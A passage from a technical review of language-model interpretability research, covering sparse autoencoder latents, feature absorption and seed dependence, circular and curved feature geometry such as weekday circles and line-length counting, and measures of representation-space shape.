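A top-k SAE avoids this shrinkage. It keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this design to a transformer trained on neural recordings, with reconstruction error as the only loss. In the example, without biases, *k* = 1 gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 1, and *k* = 2 gives an exact reconstruction.

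Dictionaries used in practice are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. They varied the number of active latents per token from 80 to 320. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

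### Naming a latent

Training gives each latent a direction but no name. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, and collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly. When there are tens of thousands of latents, they have another language model read the passages.

Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 such passages per latent and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o mini this description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the latent, at varying strengths. The description's score is the share of passages that the second copy correctly sorted as activating the latent or not, so guessing gives about 0.5.

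*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares other ways to score a description. "Detection" resembles the test above. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In "simulation", the original method, a model predicts the strength of every activation, and its predictions are correlated with the real values, but this takes much more compute.

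All of these scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active. A latent that responds only to the word "percent" can score almost perfectly. The scores don't measure whether the language model uses the latent's direction, or whether the model learned it during training.

### Parallelograms, clusters and an uneven spectrum

Li and colleagues looked for structure among decoder directions at three scales, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

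At the smallest scale, *The Geometry of Concepts* searched sparse autoencoder directions for parallelograms like the one formed by the vectors for *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*. It computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped similar differences. It also looked for trapezoids, in which two differences are parallel but unequal in length. This first search found mostly noise.

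They then examined the model's own activations for known word pairs and found a likely reason. In the earliest layer, the differences between paired words varied mainly along a direction that reflected word length, which has nothing to do with how the words are related. Suppose two coordinates encode meaning perfectly, so that the step from country to capital is always (1, 0), and a third counts letters. The step from *Austria* to *Vienna* is then (1, 0, −1), and the step from *Switzerland* to *Bern* is (1, 0, −7). The cosine between them is 0.8, and the second is five times as long as the first. Without the third coordinate, both steps are (1, 0), and the four words form a parallelogram.

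Li and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractors, grouping the word pairs by relation. The parallelograms and trapezoids then became much clearer. But this result concerns activations, not SAE directions, and the method needs labels for the relations. It also chooses the directions that make the groups tight, so some improvement comes from the method itself. Fitting the projection on some word pairs and testing it on others would give stronger evidence.

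The middle-scale result is about the SAE directions themselves. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents, they computed the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data. If two latents are both active in 10 blocks out of 100, both inactive in 80, and each active alone in 5, their phi coefficient is (10 × 80 − 5 × 5)/(15 × 85) = 0.61. They used these values, without the decoder directions, to sort the latents into clusters they call lobes.

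With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe divided mainly into short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. Li and colleagues then tested whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions:

- They clustered the latents a second time, by the cosines between their decoder directions, and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels.
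- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on held-out latents. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what random directions gave.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship. With 16,000 latents, even a modest tendency would be many standard deviations from zero.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how the whole cloud of directions spreads out. Its variance fell off roughly as a power of the principal component's rank, whereas evenly scattered directions would have about the same variance along every component. Over the first 100 components, the exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. On the fitted curve, the hundredth component therefore has about a ninth of the first's variance at layer 12, and about a third at the other two layers. They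 suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but did not test this.

### What superposition leaves unexplained

In the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, it doesn't matter which features overlap, as long as the total interference stays low. Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that this leaves out something important.

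A list of a model's features and their activations leaves out how the features are arranged. Some models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle in calendar order. Suppose someone described every feature in words and recorded how strongly each is active on every text, and someone else used this list to build a new representation space, giving each feature a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The new space would lose the calendar order. Simple superposition therefore can't be the whole story, since it implies that the new space would be as good as the original. Adding the decoder directions to the list would preserve the order, but they are a huge table of numbers and would not explain the arrangement.

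A defender of superposition might add the correlations between feature vectors to the description. One commenter on the post replied that these correlations, like a Gram matrix, determine the whole arrangement of the vectors except for its rotation. Adding them therefore assumes the structure that the theory was supposed to explain.

The lobes that Li and colleagues found fit Mendel's argument. Interference does harm only when both features are active, so one might expect a model to separate features that occur together. But two latents in the same lobe may be active in the same passage without ever being active on the same token, in which case they wouldn't interfere.

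It's less clear how common finer structure is. In another comment, one of the researchers who found the weekday circles said the team had inspected about 2,000 clusters of SAE directions in Mistral 7B, and only the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting. The researcher acknowledged that their methods might have missed others.

### Splitting and absorption

This geometry describes the latents the SAE learned, which may not match the model's features. For one thing, the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting.

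In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example of feature splitting in an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends on the dictionary, but it needn't mislead anyone about what the latents mean. Researchers can detect splitting by checking whether a probe predicts "starts with L" much better from two latents than from one.

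Absorption is more serious. It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model encodes "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), because both features are present, while other words that start with S give (1, 0). Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations exactly:

| Decoder directions | Latents for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
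|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Its first latent is active on every word that starts with S except "short". Its second latent carries the missing information, and its direction mixes the two features. No data in this example could show that "short" has two parts, because the "short" feature never occurs alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together.

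Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four artificial features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption occurred.

Chanin and colleagues also found it in Gemma. At layer 3, one latent looked like a detector for "starts with S", but on the token "short" it was inactive and a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so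 the first-letter information did come from the "short" latent.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A latent with a convincing name can therefore be an unreliable detector, and the usual naming scores may not reveal this, because a random sample of passages will rarely include the ones it misses.

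Absorption can also distort the geometry. In the example, the two true features are perpendicular, but the second dictionary's decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. Some of the similarity that Li and colleagues found between latents that occur together could therefore come from the SAE. Their tests compare the directions with random ones, so they can't separate this effect from structure in the model.

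### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, training it twice should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the output of the sixth multilayer perceptron in Pythia-160M. They trained two top-k SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights.

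The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, making the average cosine between partners as high as possible. They ran the matching once on encoder weights and once on decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. In larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

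Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One seed produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features, so a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

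Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2 for smaller ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with this penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and that longer training increased the overlap while larger dictionaries reduced it. Latents shared by more seeds had better descriptions on average, so keeping only those that recur is a sensible precaution. For vision models, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, the "archetypal" SAE, which is designed to learn stable dictionaries (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026).

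Starting every SAE from the same seed makes them look more alike but can hide how much their features depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had done this for Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They warn that a reported match between latents in neighbouring layers probably depends partly on the shared seed.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

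An SAE can also find interpretable latents in a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model at step 0, before any training. Another replaced all the trained weights with random ones of similar size, and a third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they replaced every token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that even repeats of the same word gave the model unrelated inputs.

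One study described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The control scored near chance, but in many settings the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap between the two narrowed as model size increased.

As with probes at step 0, the likely reason is that even a random network gives each token its own starting vector. An SAE can assign a latent to the vector for "table", and "the word *table*" then describes that latent accurately. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties, but stayed low in the randomised models.

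A comparison with step 0 therefore has to cover how abstract the latents are, as well as how interpretable they are. The measurements of spread suggest that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on a trained model but kept the SAE's decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. With an average of 225 active latents, the best latent identified a concept such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will have a few that match almost any concept by chance.

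On other tests the random directions did worse. They explained 58% of the variance in the activations at a setting where a fully trained SAE explained 85%. They also scored 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74, on a test that edits one fact about an entity while leaving the others alone. A "soft-frozen" SAE, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. But this constraint leaves plenty of room for learning, and the resulting directions are far from random. A vector of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value, which is far above chance in so many dimensions.

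Another experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so the SAEs' features could be checked against the true ones. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the frequent ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. A top-k SAE recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

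### The feature lottery

Latents also develop during the SAE's own training. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) tracked this process in SAEs trained for 20,000 steps on activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The main experiment used a top-k SAE with 2,048 latents, 64 of them active on each token.

Yang measured each latent's part-of-speech purity. For each latent, Yang took the 100 tokens that activate it most and calculated the share belonging to the most common part of speech among them. If 82 of the 100 are nouns, the purity is 0.82. Random tokens would give about 0.22, because nouns, the most common category, make up 21% of the test text.

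At first, a latent's purity did not predict its final purity. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.03 at step 46. It rose to 0.16 at step 261 and 0.41 at step 1,000, which is 5% of the way through training. The 10% of latents with the highest purity at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest 10%. Yang calls this a feature lottery, because much of a latent's final interpretability seems to be settled early.

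Comparing against the chance level of 0.22 overstates the effect. A better baseline is latents picked without regard to early purity, whose final purity averaged 0.58 in one run. Choosing the top tenth early therefore raises the final average by about 0.24. The rank correlation of 0.41 also means that early purity does not determine most of the final ranking. By step 10,000, the correlation had risen to 0.88.

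The effect isn't just a result of latents representing very common words. Yang divided the latents into five groups by how frequent their top tokens were, and the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.51 in every group. It was also positive for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, ranging from 0.26 to 0.41. But part-of-speech purity measures only one kind of interpretability, and a latent for place names in legal documents might matter more than you would expect from its purity.

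Yang's explanation for the result is a theory that a state where all the latents are alike becomes unstable, and each latent then settles into a direction. The theory predicts a positive correlation between early and late purity, but not its strength. Many gradual learning processes would also produce a positive correlation, so this result alone doesn't favour the theory over simpler explanations.

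The weights of Pythia-160M stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so the new latents emerged in the SAE while the language model's own features stayed the same. If researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint of a language model, a new latent could come from a change in the model, a different seed or a different path through the SAE's training. Crosscoders learn one shared dictionary for several checkpoints, which removes the need to match separate dictionaries, but their latents may also depend on how the crosscoder was trained.

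## Features that form circles, curves and higher-dimensional shapes

An SAE gives each latent one direction, so a latent can only record how strongly something is present. That doesn't suit the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends, while a circle keeps every day next to both of its neighbours.

### When a feature won't split

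A two-dimensional shape might just be two ordinary features plotted against each other. To separate the cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
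- The parts never occur together. If each breed of dog has its own direction, a mention of a poodle uses one direction and a mention of a beagle uses another.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. The coordinates of points on a circle of radius one depend on each other, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a rotated circle is the same circle. A round cloud of normally distributed points also has two dimensions, but its coordinates are independent, so it counts as two separate features.

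Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how reducible a feature is. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

### Finding the circles

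Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features, such as circles, among the decoder directions of SAEs. If an SAE had only two latents for a circle, both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE can do better by learning many directions around the circle, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity.

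The search linked any two decoder directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. Directions on opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. The researchers then rebuilt the activations using only one cluster's latents at a time and plotted the principal components.

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this method found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, with each set arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B it found the days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, and that strength set the circle's radius, so the full shape is more like a cone.

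Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the two scores, and the clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. The scores can therefore help narrow a search, but several higher-ranked clusters had no obvious meaning.

### Three days after Friday

A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is another 360/7 ≈ 51.4° around, Friday is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). Going forward three days means rotating by another 154.3° to 360°, which is the same position as 0°, so three days after Friday is Monday.

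A rotation by θ sends (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). The cosine of 154.3° is −0.90 and the sine is 0.43, so rotating by that angle moves Friday to (1, 0), apart from rounding. On a number line, 4 + 3 would give 7, and subtracting 7 would take another step. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic also learn circles.

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circles of weekdays and months to calculate, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get, so having the circles isn't enough for a model to do the calculation.

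For the intervention, they fitted a plane in which the activations for the day's name form a circle. They then moved the activation from the original day's position in the plane to another day's, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer followed the point's angle.

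The averaging removes any second copy of the day, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine which day the model uses. It doesn't show that the circle is the model's only source for the day, or that later layers calculate the answer by rotation.

The plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations in layer 8 of Mistral. Editing the SAE's plane in that layer raised the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. In layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a margin of 2.32, while the plane fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect. The SAE may therefore have found a more stable plane than the direct fit did.

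The space between the days also has meaning. In layer 30, the activation for "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday, and the activation for "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday.

### The shape can depend on the question

Dates could reasonably lie on a circle, a line or some other shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compare several candidate shapes on the same activations. For each shape, they calculate how far apart each pair of dates should be. For example, 31 December and 1 January are next to each other on a circle but at opposite ends of a line. They then look for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces these distances, and score it on held-out examples.

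The main comparison used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The prompts gave dates for three people. A circle fitted best in all three models when the question was who did something first, while separate clusters fitted best when it was who was born in a particular season. Because these models read from left to right, only activations after the date can reflect the question, so the models must rearrange the information while processing the prompt.

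Tiblias and colleagues also found that adding noise to the fitted subspaces consistently hurt the models' performance, while adding the same amount of noise to random subspaces had a negligible effect. They caution that different shapes often have similar scores, so identifying the best-fitting shape requires a statistical test.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model using a curve. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The paper examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed maximum width.

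Deciding where to break a line is hard for a language model because it receives tokens, not an image of the page. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the line has to break. The model has to count the characters so far, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't yet produced.

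Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on these early layers explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so someone who had only trained the probe might have concluded that the count lies along a straight line.

A curve in a few dimensions keeps the vectors for all the counts at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to keep neighbours distinct. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions.

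The curve also ripples, as a small example shows. Represent each angle θ on a circle by the five-dimensional vector

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)/√5

The cosine between two such vectors is (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ)/5, where δ is the angle between the two points on the original circle. It is 1 at 0°, −0.2 at 90° and 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same fall and rise between the vectors for different counts. They reproduced it in a simulation of points on a six-dimensional sphere that attract their near neighbours and repel the rest.

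### How attention compares two curves

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, along a second curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare positions on the two curves. Each head attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the current token's query.

Suppose the count *i* is at an angle of 2*i* degrees and the width *k* at 2*k* degrees. If the head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, the inner product is cos(2*k* − 2*i* − 10), which is largest when *k* − *i* = 5. A count of 45 matches a width of 50, and a count of 75 matches a width of 80. The head can therefore use one fixed rotation to detect that the end of the line is near, whatever the width. If the count and width were single numbers, the inner product would be *i* × *k*, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the boundary.

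The real heads behave much like this. In the residual stream, the cosine between the directions for count and width never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine reaches almost 1 for counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

A single boundary head can't fully determine how many characters remain on the line, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the heads' summed outputs distinguish the whole range. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary ranks a position where the line breaks above one where it doesn't about 91% of the time.

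When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the six-dimensional subspace for the character count, the model's predictions became substantially worse only where the next token was a newline. Within the same subspace, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

They also used their account of the mechanism to design an input that would make it fail. The string "@@" marks positions in records of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, disrupted the newline prediction. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. This is good evidence for the account, because the account predicted an error that ordinary text wouldn't reveal.

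The researchers could draw this curve only after they knew which quantity to plot. Their first attempts used only probes and went badly, partly because they hadn't separated the current count from the line width. They needed latents from a crosscoder with 10 million entries to identify the right quantities. A concept without an obvious numerical scale would be much harder to study this way.

### What distance along a curve might mean

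Straight-line distances can be misleading on a rippled curve. In the five-dimensional example, points 90° apart on the circle are separated by 1.55 units, while points 180° apart are separated by only 1.26. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose measuring distance along the curve instead.

They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between every two of them. For dates, the distance could be the number of days by the shorter way around the year. The theory then makes two assumptions:

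- Each value corresponds to exactly one direction in representation space, and the correspondence is continuous. A cycle of values therefore becomes a loop, though possibly a very bent one.
- For nearby values, the cosine depends only on the distance *d* between them. Formally, it equals g(d²) for some smooth function *g* that decreases at zero.

The main result follows from adding up small steps. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. When the feature's value moves a small distance d, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. The factor √(−2g′(0)) is the same everywhere, so the length of any path along the curve is that factor times the length of the matching path through the feature's values.

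In the example, the cosine for a small angle δ in radians is about 1 − δ², so the factor is √2. The length along the curve doubles with the angle, as it should, from 2.22 for 90° to 4.44 for 180°.

Modell and colleagues tested this on three features. The colours and dates came from an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and the twentieth-century years came from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using an SAE. They estimated path lengths by following steps between neighbouring points. For dates, these lengths correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar. The evidence that colours form a wheel of hues was weaker.

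The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the logarithmic scale was tried only after the plain one had failed on the same data. Any smooth curve will match some scale perfectly if the scale can be stretched to fit. The theory can fail only if someone fixes the distances in advance, as Modell and colleagues did for dates. They also had to project the colours and dates onto a few principal components first, and they found clear structure in the components they left out.

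### Steering along a line or a curve

If a feature lies on a curve, adding a fixed vector to an activation may move it off the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve.

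They then tried to move activations from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. For straight-line steering, they added half the difference between the average activations at 300 and 700. The predicted mean rose, but the spread grew far beyond 100. Moving the activations along a smooth curve, fitted through the average activations for means between 300 and 700, kept the spread much closer to 100.

The comparison favours the curve a little, because the curve uses the average activation at 500, while the straight line uses only the two ends. Someone with examples at 500 could take the difference between the activations at 300 and 500 directly. Following the curve is most useful for values that have no examples but lie between values that do.

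The statistics of these distributions don't seem to require a curve. Averaging the log probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread and means of 300 and 700 gives, up to a constant, the log probabilities of a normal distribution with that spread and a mean of 500. The unembedding is linear, so ignoring the rescaling just before it, a model could have placed these predictions along a straight line in its last layer. The failure of straight-line steering therefore reflects how Llama encodes the distributions.

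An independent reproduction found the same curves and the same advantage for steering along them. Even with the original code, it could not reproduce one set of published cosines, which measure how well a probe for one mean can be interpolated from probes for other means. A reported drop in the probes' dimension at the last layer disappeared under a different training algorithm, so it came at least partly from how the probes were fitted.

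Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers, where a researcher can choose any mean and generate examples of it. It's unclear how to draw the corresponding curve for concepts like honesty or politeness.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

SAEs represent a curve with several latents, each active along only part of it. In the counting study, ten latents covered character counts up to 150. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Together, the ten latents reconstructed the curve well, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

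Such latents are easy to misread one at a time. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 SAE latents that reconstruct this curve have automatically generated labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Geometry descriptions involving triangle sides", and none of the labels mentions rhyme.

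An SAE could also use up its latents covering curves. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens, with each latent covering a shorter arc.

Suppose a curved feature is active on 10% of tokens, and one more latent for it would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by 0.001, an average of 0.0001 across all tokens. A rare feature with no latent yet might be active on one token in 100,000, and a latent for it might reduce the loss by 0.9 each time. That averages only 0.000009, so adding another latent to the curve lowers the SAE's loss more.

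In the paper's general model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only 5.4 times as many features.

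Even one curve can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature was a curve and all others were on/off features. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

We don't know whether this happens in practice, because we don't know the true values of α and β. When the toy features varied in strength as well as position, the loss stopped improving early and the SAEs didn't keep dividing the shape. The cones that Engels and colleagues found also vary in strength, so SAEs may not keep dividing them either. Only ten of 10 million latents represent character count, which also doesn't suggest runaway division, though that is only one curve.

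### Dictionaries made of blocks

One remedy is to build the dictionary from small groups of directions. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that their team had earlier found that SAEs preserve the geometry of manifolds but scatter it over many redundant latents, which must then be regrouped through further analysis. A block-sparse featurizer learns the groups, called blocks, during training. It limits how many blocks are active, but an active block can use all of its directions.

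Suppose two blocks have values (3, 4) and (2, 0), and only one block can stay active. Their lengths are 5 and 2, so the featurizer keeps both values of the first block and sets the second block to zero. An ordinary top-k SAE limited to one active latent would keep only the 4 and lose the position within the block.

The block method recovered shapes much better than an SAE did from artificial activations built from known shapes. Fel and colleagues also tested it on trained image models, mainly DINOv3, which analyses images, and Stable Diffusion XL, which generates them. They give no results for language models. In DINOv3, most blocks had two to four effective dimensions, though each could have up to 16.

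They conclude that most concepts in these vision models are multidimensional. But a method that looks for blocks may also group several one-dimensional features into one block if they tend to occur together. The irreducibility scores from Engels and colleagues would be a natural way to check for this.

### Lines or subspaces

Like Olah, Engels and colleagues give up the claim that every feature is one-dimensional but keep the claim that features combine by addition. In their version,

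h(x) ≈ V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + …

where each *f* is now a short list of numbers and each *V* is a matrix that places it in its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other.

Describing a circle as one feature is more informative than describing it as two one-dimensional features, one for each coordinate. The formula would still work with two features, but neither coordinate would mean much on its own, and the two would never vary independently.

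The wider version of the hypothesis also needs limits. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional flat space, so saying only that the days of the week lie in a subspace is uninformative. Engels and colleagues showed something more specific for Mistral, namely that two dimensions are enough, that the days are in order, and that changing the position in that plane changes the answer. Curved features therefore refute the claim that every feature is a line, but they are consistent with a hypothesis about low-dimensional subspaces.

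Some results are evidence against the hypothesis that activations are sums of features. Sarfati and colleagues tried to reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and spread by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread, but failed. Researchers could treat mean and spread as a single two-dimensional feature, but the hypothesis would predict very little if they merged features whenever addition failed.

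*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, suggests a more radical alternative, in which an activation is a sum of points from several bounded regions. Each region is spanned by a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colours. A concept would then be defined by closeness to an example, and pushing an activation ever further in one direction would eventually take it outside the region. This is a working hypothesis, with preliminary evidence from that one model.

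## Measuring the shape of the whole representation space

Probes, sparse autoencoders and fitted curves pick out particular features. Researchers can also measure how a model's activations fill the representation space as a whole. These measurements need no labels or feature dictionary, so they are easy to repeat at every layer and checkpoint.

### The spectrum and the effective rank

Researchers run many texts through the model, record one activation for each, and subtract the average. They then find the variance along each principal component. The list of these variances, from largest to smallest, is the covariance spectrum. Dividing each variance by the total gives its share, *p*, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

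effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions the cloud uses, with minor directions counting for little. Two components that each hold half the variance have an entropy of 0.69 and an effective rank of 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the effective rank is about 1.38. The words *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, whose variance is 80% royalty and 20% gender, have an effective rank of 1.65.

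Spectral decay describes how quickly the variances in the same list fall. If the variance of the *i*-th component is proportional to i^−α, the tenth component has a tenth of the first's variance when α is 1, and a hundredth when α is 2. A cloud that is much longer in some directions than in others is anisotropic. Some researchers also use "anisotropy" for the shared offset that inflates cosine similarities.

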